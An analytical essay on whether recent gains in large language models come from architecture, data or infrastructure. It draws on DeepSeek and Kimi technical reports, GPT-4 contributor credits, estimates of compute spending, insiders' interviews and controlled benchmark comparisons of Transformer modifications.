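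Most of DeepSeek-V3's layers have 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. The model scores all 256 for each token and picks the top eight. If it sends many tokens to the same experts, the chips that hold those experts take longer and the other chips have to wait. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bias to each expert's score, which affects only the choice of experts. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts by 0.001 and raises the bias of underused ones by the same amount. Suppose that, for some token, an overloaded expert scores 0.600 and an underused one scores 0.590. After six steps the adjusted scores are 0.594 and 0.596, so the underused expert ranks higher.

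The cluster's network also influenced the design. Chips in the same server exchange data at 160 gigabytes per second, but chips in different servers exchange it at only 50. Sending tokens to experts on other servers took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek therefore limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and wrote scheduling software that computes on some tokens while others are in transit. DeepSeek calculated that, under this limit, it could raise the number of experts per token from 8 to 13 without increasing communication overhead.

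DeepSeek also did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed. Eight bits cover only a narrow range of values, so software has to rescale the numbers to fit. With one scale for a whole matrix, a single extreme value can force most of the others close to zero, where they lose precision. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 numbers in a token's vector and for every 128-by-128 block of parameters.

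The chips also introduced errors because they kept only about 14 bits when adding up products. In one test, the errors reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's software therefore moved the running total to a more precise part of the chip every 128 elements. Attention and the choice of experts stayed in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit numbers.

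The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. DeepSeek points out that this excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data.

The comparison with Llama 3 is not a controlled test, because DeepSeek used different data and drew on its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, in post-training. But using 37 billion parameters per token instead of 405 billion cuts the computation per token about elevenfold, so the mixture of experts very likely accounts for much of the saving. Meta had avoided that design because it saw it as a risk to training stability, but DeepSeek completed its run without having to return to an earlier saved copy of the model.

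DeepSeek-V3 is therefore clear evidence that architecture still mattered. It also shows how hard it can be to count architecture work separately from infrastructure work. The four-server limit is part of the model's design, but it exists to suit a particular network, and either an architecture or an infrastructure team could have proposed it.

### New attention and new optimizers in 2025 and 2026

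The Chinese company Moonshot AI kept latent attention for its Kimi K2 model. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The Kimi team argued that good human-written text was running short, so a model should learn more from each token. They tried to achieve this with a different optimizer and synthetic text.

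Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used AdamW, an optimizer that scales the change to each parameter separately. Kimi K2 used Muon, which treats a whole matrix of parameters as one object. The raw update to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in others, and Muon makes it about equally strong in all of them. This helped the model learn more per token but made some attention scores grow too large. The team's remedy, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention head against a threshold. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of technical notes, it multiplies both the query and the key matrices by:

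**√(threshold / largest score)**

With a threshold of 100 and a score of 400, both matrices shrink by half, and because the score is a product of the two, it falls to 100. The team reported no loss spikes throughout the run. To get more from good documents, it had a model rewrite factual texts passage by passage and turn mathematical texts into something like study notes. The main changes in the next version, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), were in training, which included a small share of images from early in pre-training instead of a larger share near the end.

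DeepSeek trained the larger V4 model, from 2026, on 33 trillion tokens. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. DeepSeek replaced latent attention with two kinds of attention layer that mostly alternate. One kind merges the keys and values of every four tokens into a single entry, and a small scoring network selects the 1,024 most relevant entries for each new token. The other merges every 128 tokens and uses all the resulting entries. In a million-token text, the first kind of layer stores 250,000 entries and uses 1,024 of them, while the second stores and uses about 7,800. Both also use the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. Compared with its predecessor, V3.2, V4 needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache at that length, although it has more active parameters.

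Training V4 was less smooth than training V3. Google had dealt with PaLM's loss spikes by going back to a saved copy of the model, but when DeepSeek did this with V4, the spikes came back. DeepSeek traced them to extreme values in the expert layers, which the choice of experts seemed to make worse. Using slightly out-of-date parameters to choose experts stopped this. The method added about 20% to training time while active, so the software switched it on only after a spike. DeepSeek also capped some values inside the experts. It shared both remedies without fully explaining why they work.

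Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, departs further from the standard Transformer. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and uses 16 of 896 experts for each token (*Kimi K3*, 2026). *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on how models access long texts, counts 24 layers in K3 with a form of latent attention and 69 with linear attention, which keeps a summary of fixed size and updates it at every token. In this respect linear attention resembles the recurrent networks that the Transformer replaced, but newer algorithms let chips process a text in large chunks during training. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) report in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that many people were surprised by how unconventional K3's techniques were.

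Late in K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's optimisation of low-level GPU code, according to Kimi (2026).

| Model | Attention | Experts used per token | Optimizer | Data and synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | Heads share keys and values | None (dense) | AdamW | 15.6 trillion tokens; Llama 2 helped to grade web pages |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Latent attention | 8 of 256, plus 1 shared | AdamW | 14.8 trillion tokens; more mathematics and code than in V2 |
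| Kimi K2 (2025) | Latent attention | Very sparse; 3% of parameters active | Muon with QK-Clip | 15.5 trillion tokens; rewritten factual and mathematical texts |
| Olmo 3 32B (2025) | Limited window in three of every four layers | None (dense) | AdamW | 5.5 trillion tokens in the main run; mixture chosen with tiny models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | Two kinds of compressed attention | 6 of 384, plus 1 shared | Mostly Muon | 33 trillion tokens; more long documents, and examples of agents at work |
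| Kimi K3 (2026) | Linear attention in 69 of 93 layers | 16 of 896 | Muon, applied to each head separately | Datasets not released |

Developers also continued to borrow each other's designs, which lets a few architecture teams change what the whole field builds. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model, built under a South Korean government project, that uses DeepSeek's latent attention. Its developers chose 64 attention heads based on the Kimi team's findings. Raschka (2025) observes in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that by the end of 2025, open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) had largely converged on mixtures of experts and some more efficient form of attention.

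### Are the changes for capability or for cost?

Most of the changes to attention make models cheaper to run, especially on long texts. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* puts the cache for a million tokens at about 23 gibibytes for Kimi K3 and about 13 times as much for Llama 3.1 70B. The Llama cache would fill the memory of roughly four H100 chips. Raschka also attributes the spread of linear attention to cost, because companies lose a lot of money serving their models and the savings justify the engineering work.

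Some other changes are meant to improve the model's quality. A.X K2's developers chose fewer attention heads to save computation, but they also added a gate to each head's output because it lowered the loss. In V4, DeepSeek changed the connections between layers to strengthen the model, and Moonshot made a related change in K3. Both DeepSeek models also learn to predict the token after the next one, which improved test scores and can speed up text generation.

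Efficiency and capability are hard to separate as aims. A mixture of experts reduces the compute needed for training, and a lab can use what it saves to train a larger model or train on more text. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, tend to do better when they write more. DeepSeek argues that the compute ordinary attention needs on long texts was limiting these gains, so more efficient attention should make models more capable. Moonshot goes further in *Kimi Linear*, reporting that its mostly linear design beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. If that holds at K3's size, the design saves compute without losing quality.

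The essay *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* attributes most of the gains in coding and mathematics to better datasets. It cites Qwen2.5-Math, an Alibaba model whose developers gathered up to a trillion tokens of mathematics. It also points out that small models learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written answers, without the reinforcement learning that had produced them. These are good reasons to think that data largely determines which skills a model has. They are weaker evidence about the cost of reaching a given skill level, because a cheaper architecture lets a lab train on more data with the same budget.

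The published results seldom separate these causes. The smaller V4 model, Flash, has 13 billion active parameters, against 37 billion for V3.2. In DeepSeek's tests of the two base models, Flash scored higher on most but lower on some, including a coding test (56.8 against 63.9). By the rule of thumb, training Flash took about a quarter less compute than training DeepSeek-V3, but used more than twice as much text. DeepSeek credits architecture, data and training methods together.

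Kimi likewise says that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and attributes the gain to architecture, training and data. Because the figure combines these effects, either linear attention or the data recipe could account for most of the gain.

### What labs leave out

OpenAI disclosed much less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. In its March 2023 report, it withheld the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute, the training method and the construction of the dataset, citing competition and safety. The report gives more detail about how OpenAI divided the work, in its list of contributors, than about the model.

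In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on generative AI papers it considered strategic. Under such a rule, researchers who invent a better form of attention may publish it late or never. A drop in architecture papers from the largest labs is therefore weak evidence that they do less architecture research, since they have the most reason to hold back their most valuable results.

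Labs that release their models' parameters can't hide the architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. The layout of K3's attention layers, for example, is in the configuration file that Moonshot released with the model. At launch, before the parameters came out, Moonshot had not disclosed the number of active parameters or the training data, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*. The datasets stayed private even after the parameters were released, though Moonshot described how it collected them, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*.

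DeepSeek's reports have the same imbalance. The V3 report has about five pages on architecture, ten on infrastructure and one on constructing the training data. The V4 report has about nine pages each on architecture and infrastructure, and less than one on the data. DeepSeek mentions filtering out machine-generated pages and adding scientific papers, but it doesn't give the share of any kind of text. The company more than doubled its training text between the two models, so it probably did more work on data than the page counts suggest. Reports on open-weight models probably overstate how much of the work is architecture and understate how much is data.

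Reports also usually leave out the designs and data sources that a lab tried and rejected. An architecture team may test fifty designs and keep one, and a data team may reject most of the sources it tries. Some models also never appear in reports. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* describes labs that train larger models for internal use, because these would cost too much to serve, and then use their output to train the smaller models they release. A report on one of those smaller models could describe its architecture and data accurately and still omit the larger model that much of its ability came from.

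## Staff credits, compute accounts and insiders' statements

Contributor lists and accounts of compute spending cover some work that technical reports omit, because even rejected designs took staff time and compute.

### Who worked on GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits people by team. These are the six teams it lists under pre-training, apart from separate groups for long texts and images:

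| Pre-training team | Names | Share of credits |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 36 | 34% |
| Training run babysitting | 24 | 22% |
| Optimization and architecture | 15 | 14% |
| Distributed training infrastructure | 14 | 13% |
| Compute cluster scaling | 10 | 9% |
| Hardware correctness | 8 | 7% |

"Babysitting" means watching the run and fixing what goes wrong. The 14% includes optimization, which is how training adjusts the parameters, so architecture alone makes up less than that.

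The 107 credits belong to 68 people, because many were on several teams. All 14 members of the infrastructure team also babysat the run, as did seven of the 15 people in optimization and architecture. The other eight were on none of the other five teams. Optimization and architecture therefore included 22% of the 68 people, but it was the only team for just 12%. If everyone divided their time equally among their teams, it took up about 15% of the work.

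OpenAI also names 18 core contributors to pre-training, with their titles. Only two titles mention architecture, and both combine it with data. Nick Ryder was "architecture & data lead" and Alex Paino was the vice lead. More than half of the titles refer to computing systems work, such as throughput, uptime, networking or hardware correctness.

Other parts of the project also involved architecture work. Seven people did architecture research for GPT-4's image input, and seven did research on longer texts, including an "attention architecture lead". These groups include 28 people in all, although some probably did little design work. Post-training had no architecture team, while 39 people contributed to its datasets and 25 to its data infrastructure.

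The 2017 Transformer paper used a public dataset and a single machine, and all eight of its authors worked on design or code. GPT-4 had more people working on design, at least 15, but they were a much smaller share of the total. A lab can put more people into architecture than before while its other teams grow faster.

As with GPT-3, the comparison exaggerates the change, because OpenAI also credited lawyers, designers and communications staff. Two of the 36 people on the data team also appear under "Legal", presumably because collecting text raises copyright and privacy questions. Łukasz Kaiser, one of the eight Transformer authors, led the GPT-4 work on long texts and was also on the data team.

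### Credits in later reports

Few later reports credit people by role. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) does, and lists 21 people under architecture, 68 under pre-training data and 73 under post-training. Another 55 people worked on NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit number format. Nvidia sells the chips that use this format, so it has a reason to invest in it that most model developers lack.

Roles overlap at Nvidia too. Seven of its 21 architecture contributors are also on the pre-training data team, and Mostofa Patwary appears in seven groups, including data, architecture, compression and leadership.

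*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (Lialikova, Taekina and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller project, a base model with 80 billion parameters. It credits eight people with architecture, 17 with data curation and model development, eight with evaluation and three with the systems for running the model. No name appears twice. The people credited with architecture make up 22% of the names, the same as the share of GPT-4's pre-training staff who worked on optimization and architecture.

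The credits list about 2.4 names under data for every name under architecture at OpenAI, 3.2 at Nvidia and 2.1 in the AliceAI project. By this count, more people seem to work on data than on architecture. The ratios don't show a trend since 2023, because the organisations and their categories differ. For example, AliceAI's data group includes model development, and OpenAI's architecture group includes optimization.

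Other reports are even harder to compare. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues put architecture, infrastructure and training methods into a single group of 14 people, four of whom also acquired data. They note that people moved freely between teams. Nvidia stopped dividing contributors by role in the report on its next models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), which has one alphabetical list.

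Counting names is also a crude way to measure effort. A lawyer who gave advice for a week counts as much as an engineer who worked on the model for a year. Credits leave out contractors who write or grade training examples, which makes data work look smaller than it is. They also leave out AI agents. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If agents take over some kinds of work sooner than others, the number of people in a team will become a less and less reliable measure of how much work it does.

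### How labs spend their compute

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running its models for users. The estimate is based on press reports about documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. According to these reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1 billion on research compute. The $1 billion was one year's share of a cost OpenAI was spreading over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full research cost $2 billion, and added this to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research.

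Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced. The most expensive of these runs was probably GPT-4.5's. Epoch AI assumed that this run used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. For example, using 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $350 million.

Final runs remain a small share of the total under different assumptions about how OpenAI spread its research costs. If it spread them over one year instead of two, the total would be $4 billion and final runs would make up about 12% of it. If it spread them over three years, the total would be $6 billion and the share would be about 8%.

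The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research and development compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026) used these figures in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* to check whether OpenAI was unusual.

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
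| R&D compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Estimated share for final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

The companies disclosed the spending, but Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, which include post-training. They matched each period with models released about three months later and converted each model's training compute into dollars:

**cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour**

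Denain and Wu assumed Nvidia H800 chips, which have a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that a training run achieves. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 1.1 million chip-hours, which cost $2.2 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu thought that pre-training utilisation was probably between 15% and 35% and the hourly price between $1.50 and $3. At the extremes of these ranges, the same run costs $1.2 million or $5.6 million. They drew 50,000 random combinations of such values to get a range for each company. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, and its cost is harder to estimate. The article puts its utilisation at 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix.

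MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on Hailuo, its video generator, whose training compute is uncertain. Without the Hailuo models, the estimated share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the company's other models, because Denain and Wu could remove Hailuo's final runs but not the research behind them.

All these shares are of spending. Final runs probably account for a higher share of computation, because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If experiments got half as much computation per dollar as final runs, final runs that took 10% of the spending would account for 18% of the computation.

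The three companies therefore spent most of their research and development compute on work other than the final training runs of released models. With only three companies, Denain and Wu could not tell why the shares differ. They expected developers behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since those developers can copy what has worked elsewhere. MiniMax fits this expectation, but Z.ai doesn't. The main run of SmolLM3, Hugging Face's small open model, took about 63% of the compute its team reported. That also fits, but the figure covers a single project, while a company's total includes research for models that may come years later or never.

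Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to its filing for a stock market listing. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of this went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on research and development compute in six months, close to OpenAI's total for all of 2024. In the third quarter, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure for all purposes, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI.

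Spending outside final runs covers more than architecture research. Much of it is for experiments, but the Olmo team's tiny models, Meta's annealing tests and DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments all served to choose data or decide how much of it to use, not to test a new architecture. Denain and Wu also include in this spending the cost of generating synthetic data and training models that a company never releases. A large trial run before the final one may test a new architecture, a new dataset and new training software together, so even the lab could not divide its cost neatly between them.

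Architecture research could therefore account for almost none of OpenAI's remaining $4.5 billion, or for a large part of it. Even five percent would be $225 million of compute, about seven times what MiniMax spent on all its final runs.

### Money for data

Spending on data is even harder to find. Epoch AI's breakdown of expenses at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai has no category for data. Its categories are research and development compute, other compute, staff (which it could not separate out for Anthropic) and everything else. The cost of generating synthetic text would fall under compute, data engineers' salaries under staff, and payments to outside suppliers probably under everything else.

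The best figures for human data come from suppliers and press reports. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI, a company that hires people to write and grade training examples, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. That revenue came from several customers, so it doesn't show how much any one lab spent. In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion over the following year on training environments. These are simulated workplaces, websites or programs in which a model practises tasks and software scores the result. Anthropic may not have gone on to spend that much, but $1 billion would equal a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024.

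Job advertisements also suggest a shift toward data and post-training. Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* that in March 2026 Anthropic was recruiting for several teams that build or buy training environments, and xAI had 27 openings for human data work.

### What insiders say about data and architecture

People inside the labs can see experiments that outsiders can't. James Betker (2023), in *The "it" in AI models is the dataset*, drew on almost a year of training generative models at OpenAI. He wrote that almost every sufficiently large model, given the same dataset and enough training, ends up behaving the same way. For example, large image generators built on convolutional networks produce the same pictures as ones built on Transformers. He concluded that the dataset determines a model's behaviour, and that architecture,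 optimizer and other settings do not.

Betker's argument is about how models behave after enough training, but a lab also has to pay for that training. He described everything other than the dataset as a means of efficiently applying compute to it, and efficiency is the main advantage of a better architecture. If two designs eventually learn the same behaviour but one needs three times as much compute, the choice matters a great deal to a lab with a fixed budget.

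His post is a short personal observation, not company publicity, and he had no obvious commercial reason to favour data over architecture. It includes no measurements, and its examples are image generators. It is reasonable evidence that designs which already work well tend to learn similar things from the same data, but much weaker evidence that architecture has little effect on progress.

OpenAI gave a fuller account of GPT-4.5 in a company video in April 2025, in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, interviewed Alex Paino, Amin Tootoonchian and Daniel Selsam, who had worked on the model. The GPT-4 credits list Paino as vice lead for architecture and data, Tootoonchian as a lead for systems and networking, and Selsam as a member of the data team. They said preparations began about two years before the release and included large trial runs. The training run started with some problems still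 unsolved, and new ones appeared because rare hardware faults become common when a run uses so many chips. Several apparently separate faults turned out to have one cause, a bug in a widely used software library.

The GPT-4.5 staff also said that data was becoming the main limit because compute was growing faster than the supply of text. This supports the common account that frontier work has shifted to data and systems. But the staff wanted to solve the problem with algorithms that learn more from the same text. These could be new training methods or new architectures, so a shortage of data can create a need for architecture research.

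The GPT-4.5 account is valuable because it comes from people who did the work and talked openly about what went wrong. But it is OpenAI's own video, and the staff could describe a software bug more freely than an architecture that the company keeps secret. Engineering problems therefore probably took up a larger share of the conversation than of the work.

Nick Joseph, Anthropic's head of pre-training, made a similar point in a 2025 interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, saying that his team had mostly needed engineers who could solve very hard bugs. He was hiring such engineers, and he had the same reasons as OpenAI's staff to say little about design.

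Bob McGrew, a former head of research at OpenAI, took a more mixed view in *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, a 2025 podcast by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. He argued that Transformers, scaled-up pre-training and reasoning were the fundamental ideas, that all three were already known, and that people looking back from 2035 would see nothing new of that importance. But he also called better architectures "the real lever for pre-training in 2025".

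McGrew reasoned that a model's intelligence grows with the logarithm of its training compute, so each equal gain needs several times as much compute as the one before. A lab that has already used its whole data centre for a training run has to wait years for a bigger data centre. In the meantime, it can change the architecture so that the model costs less to run or handles longer texts, which also helps it to reason. The lab must then repeat pre-training and reasoning training on the new design. On this view, architecture work continues within a settled framework, much as it did at DeepSeek and Moonshot.

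McGrew had left OpenAI by then, so he had less reason to promote its current plans. But he had helped develop two of the three ideas he called fundamental, so he may overrate them. He admitted that he half hoped to be wrong. He also recalled reading academic papers and recognising things OpenAI had found long before, which is another sign that published work lags behind what labs know.

The best-known argument for a return to research came from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said scaling appealed to companies because more compute and data reliably gave a better model, which made it a low-risk way to spend money. But the supply of text is finite, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models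 can do. He thought models still generalise much worse than people, and that fixing this would need new ideas, tested on large computers.

Sutskever has an unusually good record, having worked on both the 2012 image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom and the early GPT models. He also has a clear interest, because his company, Safe Superintelligence, has far less compute than OpenAI or Google and can compete only if ideas matter more than scale.

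He agrees with the common account that companies mainly scaled up a known recipe from 2020 to 2025, but he disagrees about what should come next. By research he means more than architecture. Much of what he discussed was how models learn, including ways to give a model feedback on its progress during a long task. Labs could take his advice and hire many more researchers while still training Transformers.

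## Controlled tests of architecture changes

Betker thought architecture made little difference to how a model behaves, while McGrew called it the real lever for pre-training. Neither gave measurements, but researchers who ran large controlled comparisons have found that most proposed changes to the Transformer do not help when someone other than their inventors tries them.

### Google's comparison in 2021

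*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) tested more than 40 changes to the Transformer in one codebase at Google. The baseline had 223 million parameters and was trained on 34 billion tokens. All models shared a learning rate and most other settings, and each was then fine-tuned on language understanding, summarisation and question answering.

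Most changes did not help. Of the 51 variants in their results, 15 finished with a lower loss than the baseline, some by less than 0.01. The useful changes were mostly of three kinds:

- Small changes, such as SwiGLU, a different function inside the feed-forward layer, which cut the loss from 1.838 to 1.789.
- Changes that added parameters or slowed the model down, such as a mixture of experts.
- Changes that their inventors had developed in the same codebase.

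The Evolved Transformer, which Google found through an expensive automated search, ended with a loss of 1.863, slightly higher than the baseline's, but used about a tenth less computation.

Changes from the same codebase had succeeded, so the team suspected that many gains depend on details of the software. They also checked for programming mistakes by asking the inventors of 12 techniques to review the team's code. The six who replied all said it was correct. To see whether better settings would help, the team tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat the first attempt, and the best cut its early loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the baseline's 2.182.

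Most ideas failed the 2021 test, but several that passed have lasted. SwiGLU and a simpler form of normalisation (the step that rescales a vector to a standard size) are now common in open models, and mixtures of experts are common in the largest ones.

### Tencent's comparison in 2026

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) repeated the exercise with newer changes and larger models. It tested 19 modifications, although the paper refers to 20 because it counts the unmodified baseline. Each model had about 1.2 billion parameters and trained on the same 23 billion tokens with the same settings. The main measure was the average score on 12 tests of skills such as common sense, science and reading comprehension.

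Two training runs of the same design never give quite the same result, partly because each starts from random parameter values. To measure this noise, the team trained the baseline three times and got average scores of 48.20%, 48.15% and 48.53%. The mean is 48.29%, and the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the mean, is 0.21 points. They then expressed every result as a multiple of this noise floor:

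**z = (score − baseline mean) / baseline standard deviation**

Softpick, which sets below-average attention weights to zero, scored 49.22%, which is 0.93 points (about 4.5 standard deviations) above the baseline. Value-Residual, which lets later layers reuse the first layer's values, gained 0.17 points, which is less than one standard deviation and could easily be luck.

Testing many changes at once also raises the chance of a false success. If researchers accept any result that luck would produce less than 5% of the time, 19 useless changes have a 62% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁹) of producing at least one false success. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by multiplying each result's probability by the number of tests. HybridNorm, which moves some of the normalisation to after the feed-forward layer, scored 3.2 standard deviations above the baseline, a gap that luck would produce about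 0.14% of the time. Multiplying by 19 gives 2.7%, which is still below 5%. For QK-Norm, which normalises queries and keys before comparing them, the correction raises the probability from 1.2% to 23%, so the result no longer passes.

Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, but only Softpick and HybridNorm remained significant after the correction. Seven scored within two standard deviations of the baseline, and six scored more than two below it. The table gives some of the results.

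| Change | Difference at 1.2 billion parameters (points) | Standard deviations | Difference at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | +0.93 | +4.5 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | +0.67 | +3.2 | Training diverged |
| QK-Norm | +0.53 | +2.5 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GeGLU (a relative of SwiGLU) | +0.34 | +1.6 | +1.69 |
| Hyper-connections | −2.03 | −9.8 | Training diverged |
| Attention residuals | −6.11 | −29.5 | −6.67 |
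| Scalable softmax (SSMax) | −6.21 | −29.9 | Training diverged |
| Sigmoid attention | −16.12 | −77.7 | −18.03 |

Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, but these calculations treat that estimate as exact. Zhao and colleagues also compared three Softpick runs with the three baseline runs, using a test that allows for small samples, and got a p-value of 0.53%. They did not correct it for the number of changes tested. A correction seems appropriate because Softpick was the best of 19 changes, and multiplying by 19 gives 10%. By this stricter standard, even Softpick's improvement is unproven. The largest drops are too big for this uncertainty to matter.

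The team then trained 12 of the modified models, and the baseline, at 3 billion parameters. HybridNorm diverged in all three attempts, between steps 2,800 and 3,500, which is unlikely to be chance. A plausible cause is that the larger model had 28 layers instead of 24, and normalising after a layer instead of before it is known to make deep networks harder to train.

The team finished training seven models at 3 billion parameters, each with a change that had looked at least slightly promising, and all seven beat the baseline. This is more encouraging than the paper's title suggests. However, the team trained the larger baseline only once, and one unlucky run would make all seven changes look better. That probably explains part of the gains, since the larger baseline beat the smaller one by only 1.6 points with 2.5 times the compute, and QK-Norm with GeGLU appeared to add slightly more than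 that.

The gap between the two baselines also gives a rough estimate of the smallest improvement the 1.2-billion-parameter test could detect. To stay significant after the correction, a change had to gain about three standard deviations, or 0.63 points. If 2.5 times the compute adds 1.6 points, then 0.63 points corresponds to about 1.4 times the compute, or somewhat less if the larger baseline scored low by chance. A change with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 could therefore easily fail the test, although it would be worth a lot of money to a frontier lab.

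### When loss and task scores disagree

Architecture researchers often compare losses because loss is easy to measure and less noisy than test scores. Loss was a reasonable guide to task performance in 2021, when Narang and colleagues found that ranking their models by either gave a similar order. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for question answering.

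Some of the 2026 results were very different:

| Model | Loss on unseen text | Average task score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.489 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid attention | 2.547 (2.4% worse) | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 2.563 (3.0% worse) | 42.1% |
| Attention residuals | 2.817 (13% worse) | 42.2% |

Sigmoid attention replaces softmax with a sigmoid, so the attention weights no longer have to sum to one. Its loss was only 2.4% worse than the baseline's, but its task score was 16 points lower. SSMax had a worse loss than sigmoid attention but scored 10 points higher on the tasks, so a researcher judging by loss alone would choose the lower-scoring method.

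On Kaplan and colleagues' scaling curve, making up even a 2.4% difference in loss would take over a third more parameters. The loss was therefore enough to show that sigmoid attention was a poor choice, but it didn't show how poor a choice it was.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that without competition between positions, the model can't focus on a single important word. They report that its score on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 42% to almost zero, and that the other 11 tests lost 3 to 8 points each. Those losses would lower the average by at most 11 points, not 16. An average of 32% is also close to what guessing would score on these tests, which is strange for a model that predicts ordinary text nearly as well as the baseline.

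One possible cause is the team's implementation, which divides each attention weight by the length of the text. All the texts used for training and for measuring the loss had 1,024 tokens, but test questions are usually shorter. If the software used the actual length, a 128-token question would get weights eight times as large as in training. SSMax's formula also depends on length. The 16-point gap is good evidence that a serious failure may not show up in the loss, but it is weak evidence about sigmoid attention itself because the team did not test this explanation.

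Individual test scores can mislead too. When Zhao and colleagues retrained the baseline on a different make of chip, its average score changed by 0.01 points, but one test score rose by 2.9 points and another fell by 2.1. A researcher who picked a favourable test could therefore report a gain where there was none.

### Hyper-connections

Two designs that did badly in the Tencent tests, hyper-connections and attention residuals, have worked well elsewhere. Both change the residual connection, which adds each layer's output to a running total:

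**new h = h + f(h)**

Here h is a token's vector and f(h) is the layer's output. Adding f(h) to h lets information pass through many layers without each layer having to reproduce it.

*Hyper-Connections* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proposed keeping several copies of the hidden state h, called streams. Learned weights control how much a layer reads from each stream, how much of its output goes to each, and how the streams mix. The ByteDance team tested the method on models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each trained on 500 billion tokens. With four streams, the 1-billion-parameter model's average task score rose from 62.5% to 63.8%. A 7-billion-parameter mixture of experts reached the baseline's loss 1.8 times as fast.

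Zhao and colleagues suggest that their own models were too small to benefit. They wrongly state that the original gains came from a model with 671 billion parameters, when ByteDance found gains at 1 billion. They also write that DeepSeek-V3, which does have 671 billion parameters, used hyper-connections. But *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), by DeepSeek's own researchers, cites V3 as an example of the ordinary residual connection. DeepSeek adopted a modified form of hyper-connections in V4.

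A more likely reason for the poor result is that Zhao and colleagues left out the mixing between streams, because their software did not give them access to each layer's input. In an ablation by Xie and colleagues, mixing alone lowered the loss by 0.022, compared with 0.027 for the full method. Tencent therefore tested a simplified design without the part that provides most of the benefit.

DeepSeek found a problem with the original design. In a 27-billion-parameter model, the loss suddenly rose at around step 12,000. Each layer's mixing can make the signal slightly larger, and these increases multiply from layer to layer. If every layer increased the signal by 10%, for example, 60 layers would make it about 300 times as large. Xie and colleagues measured amplification of up to 3,000 times.

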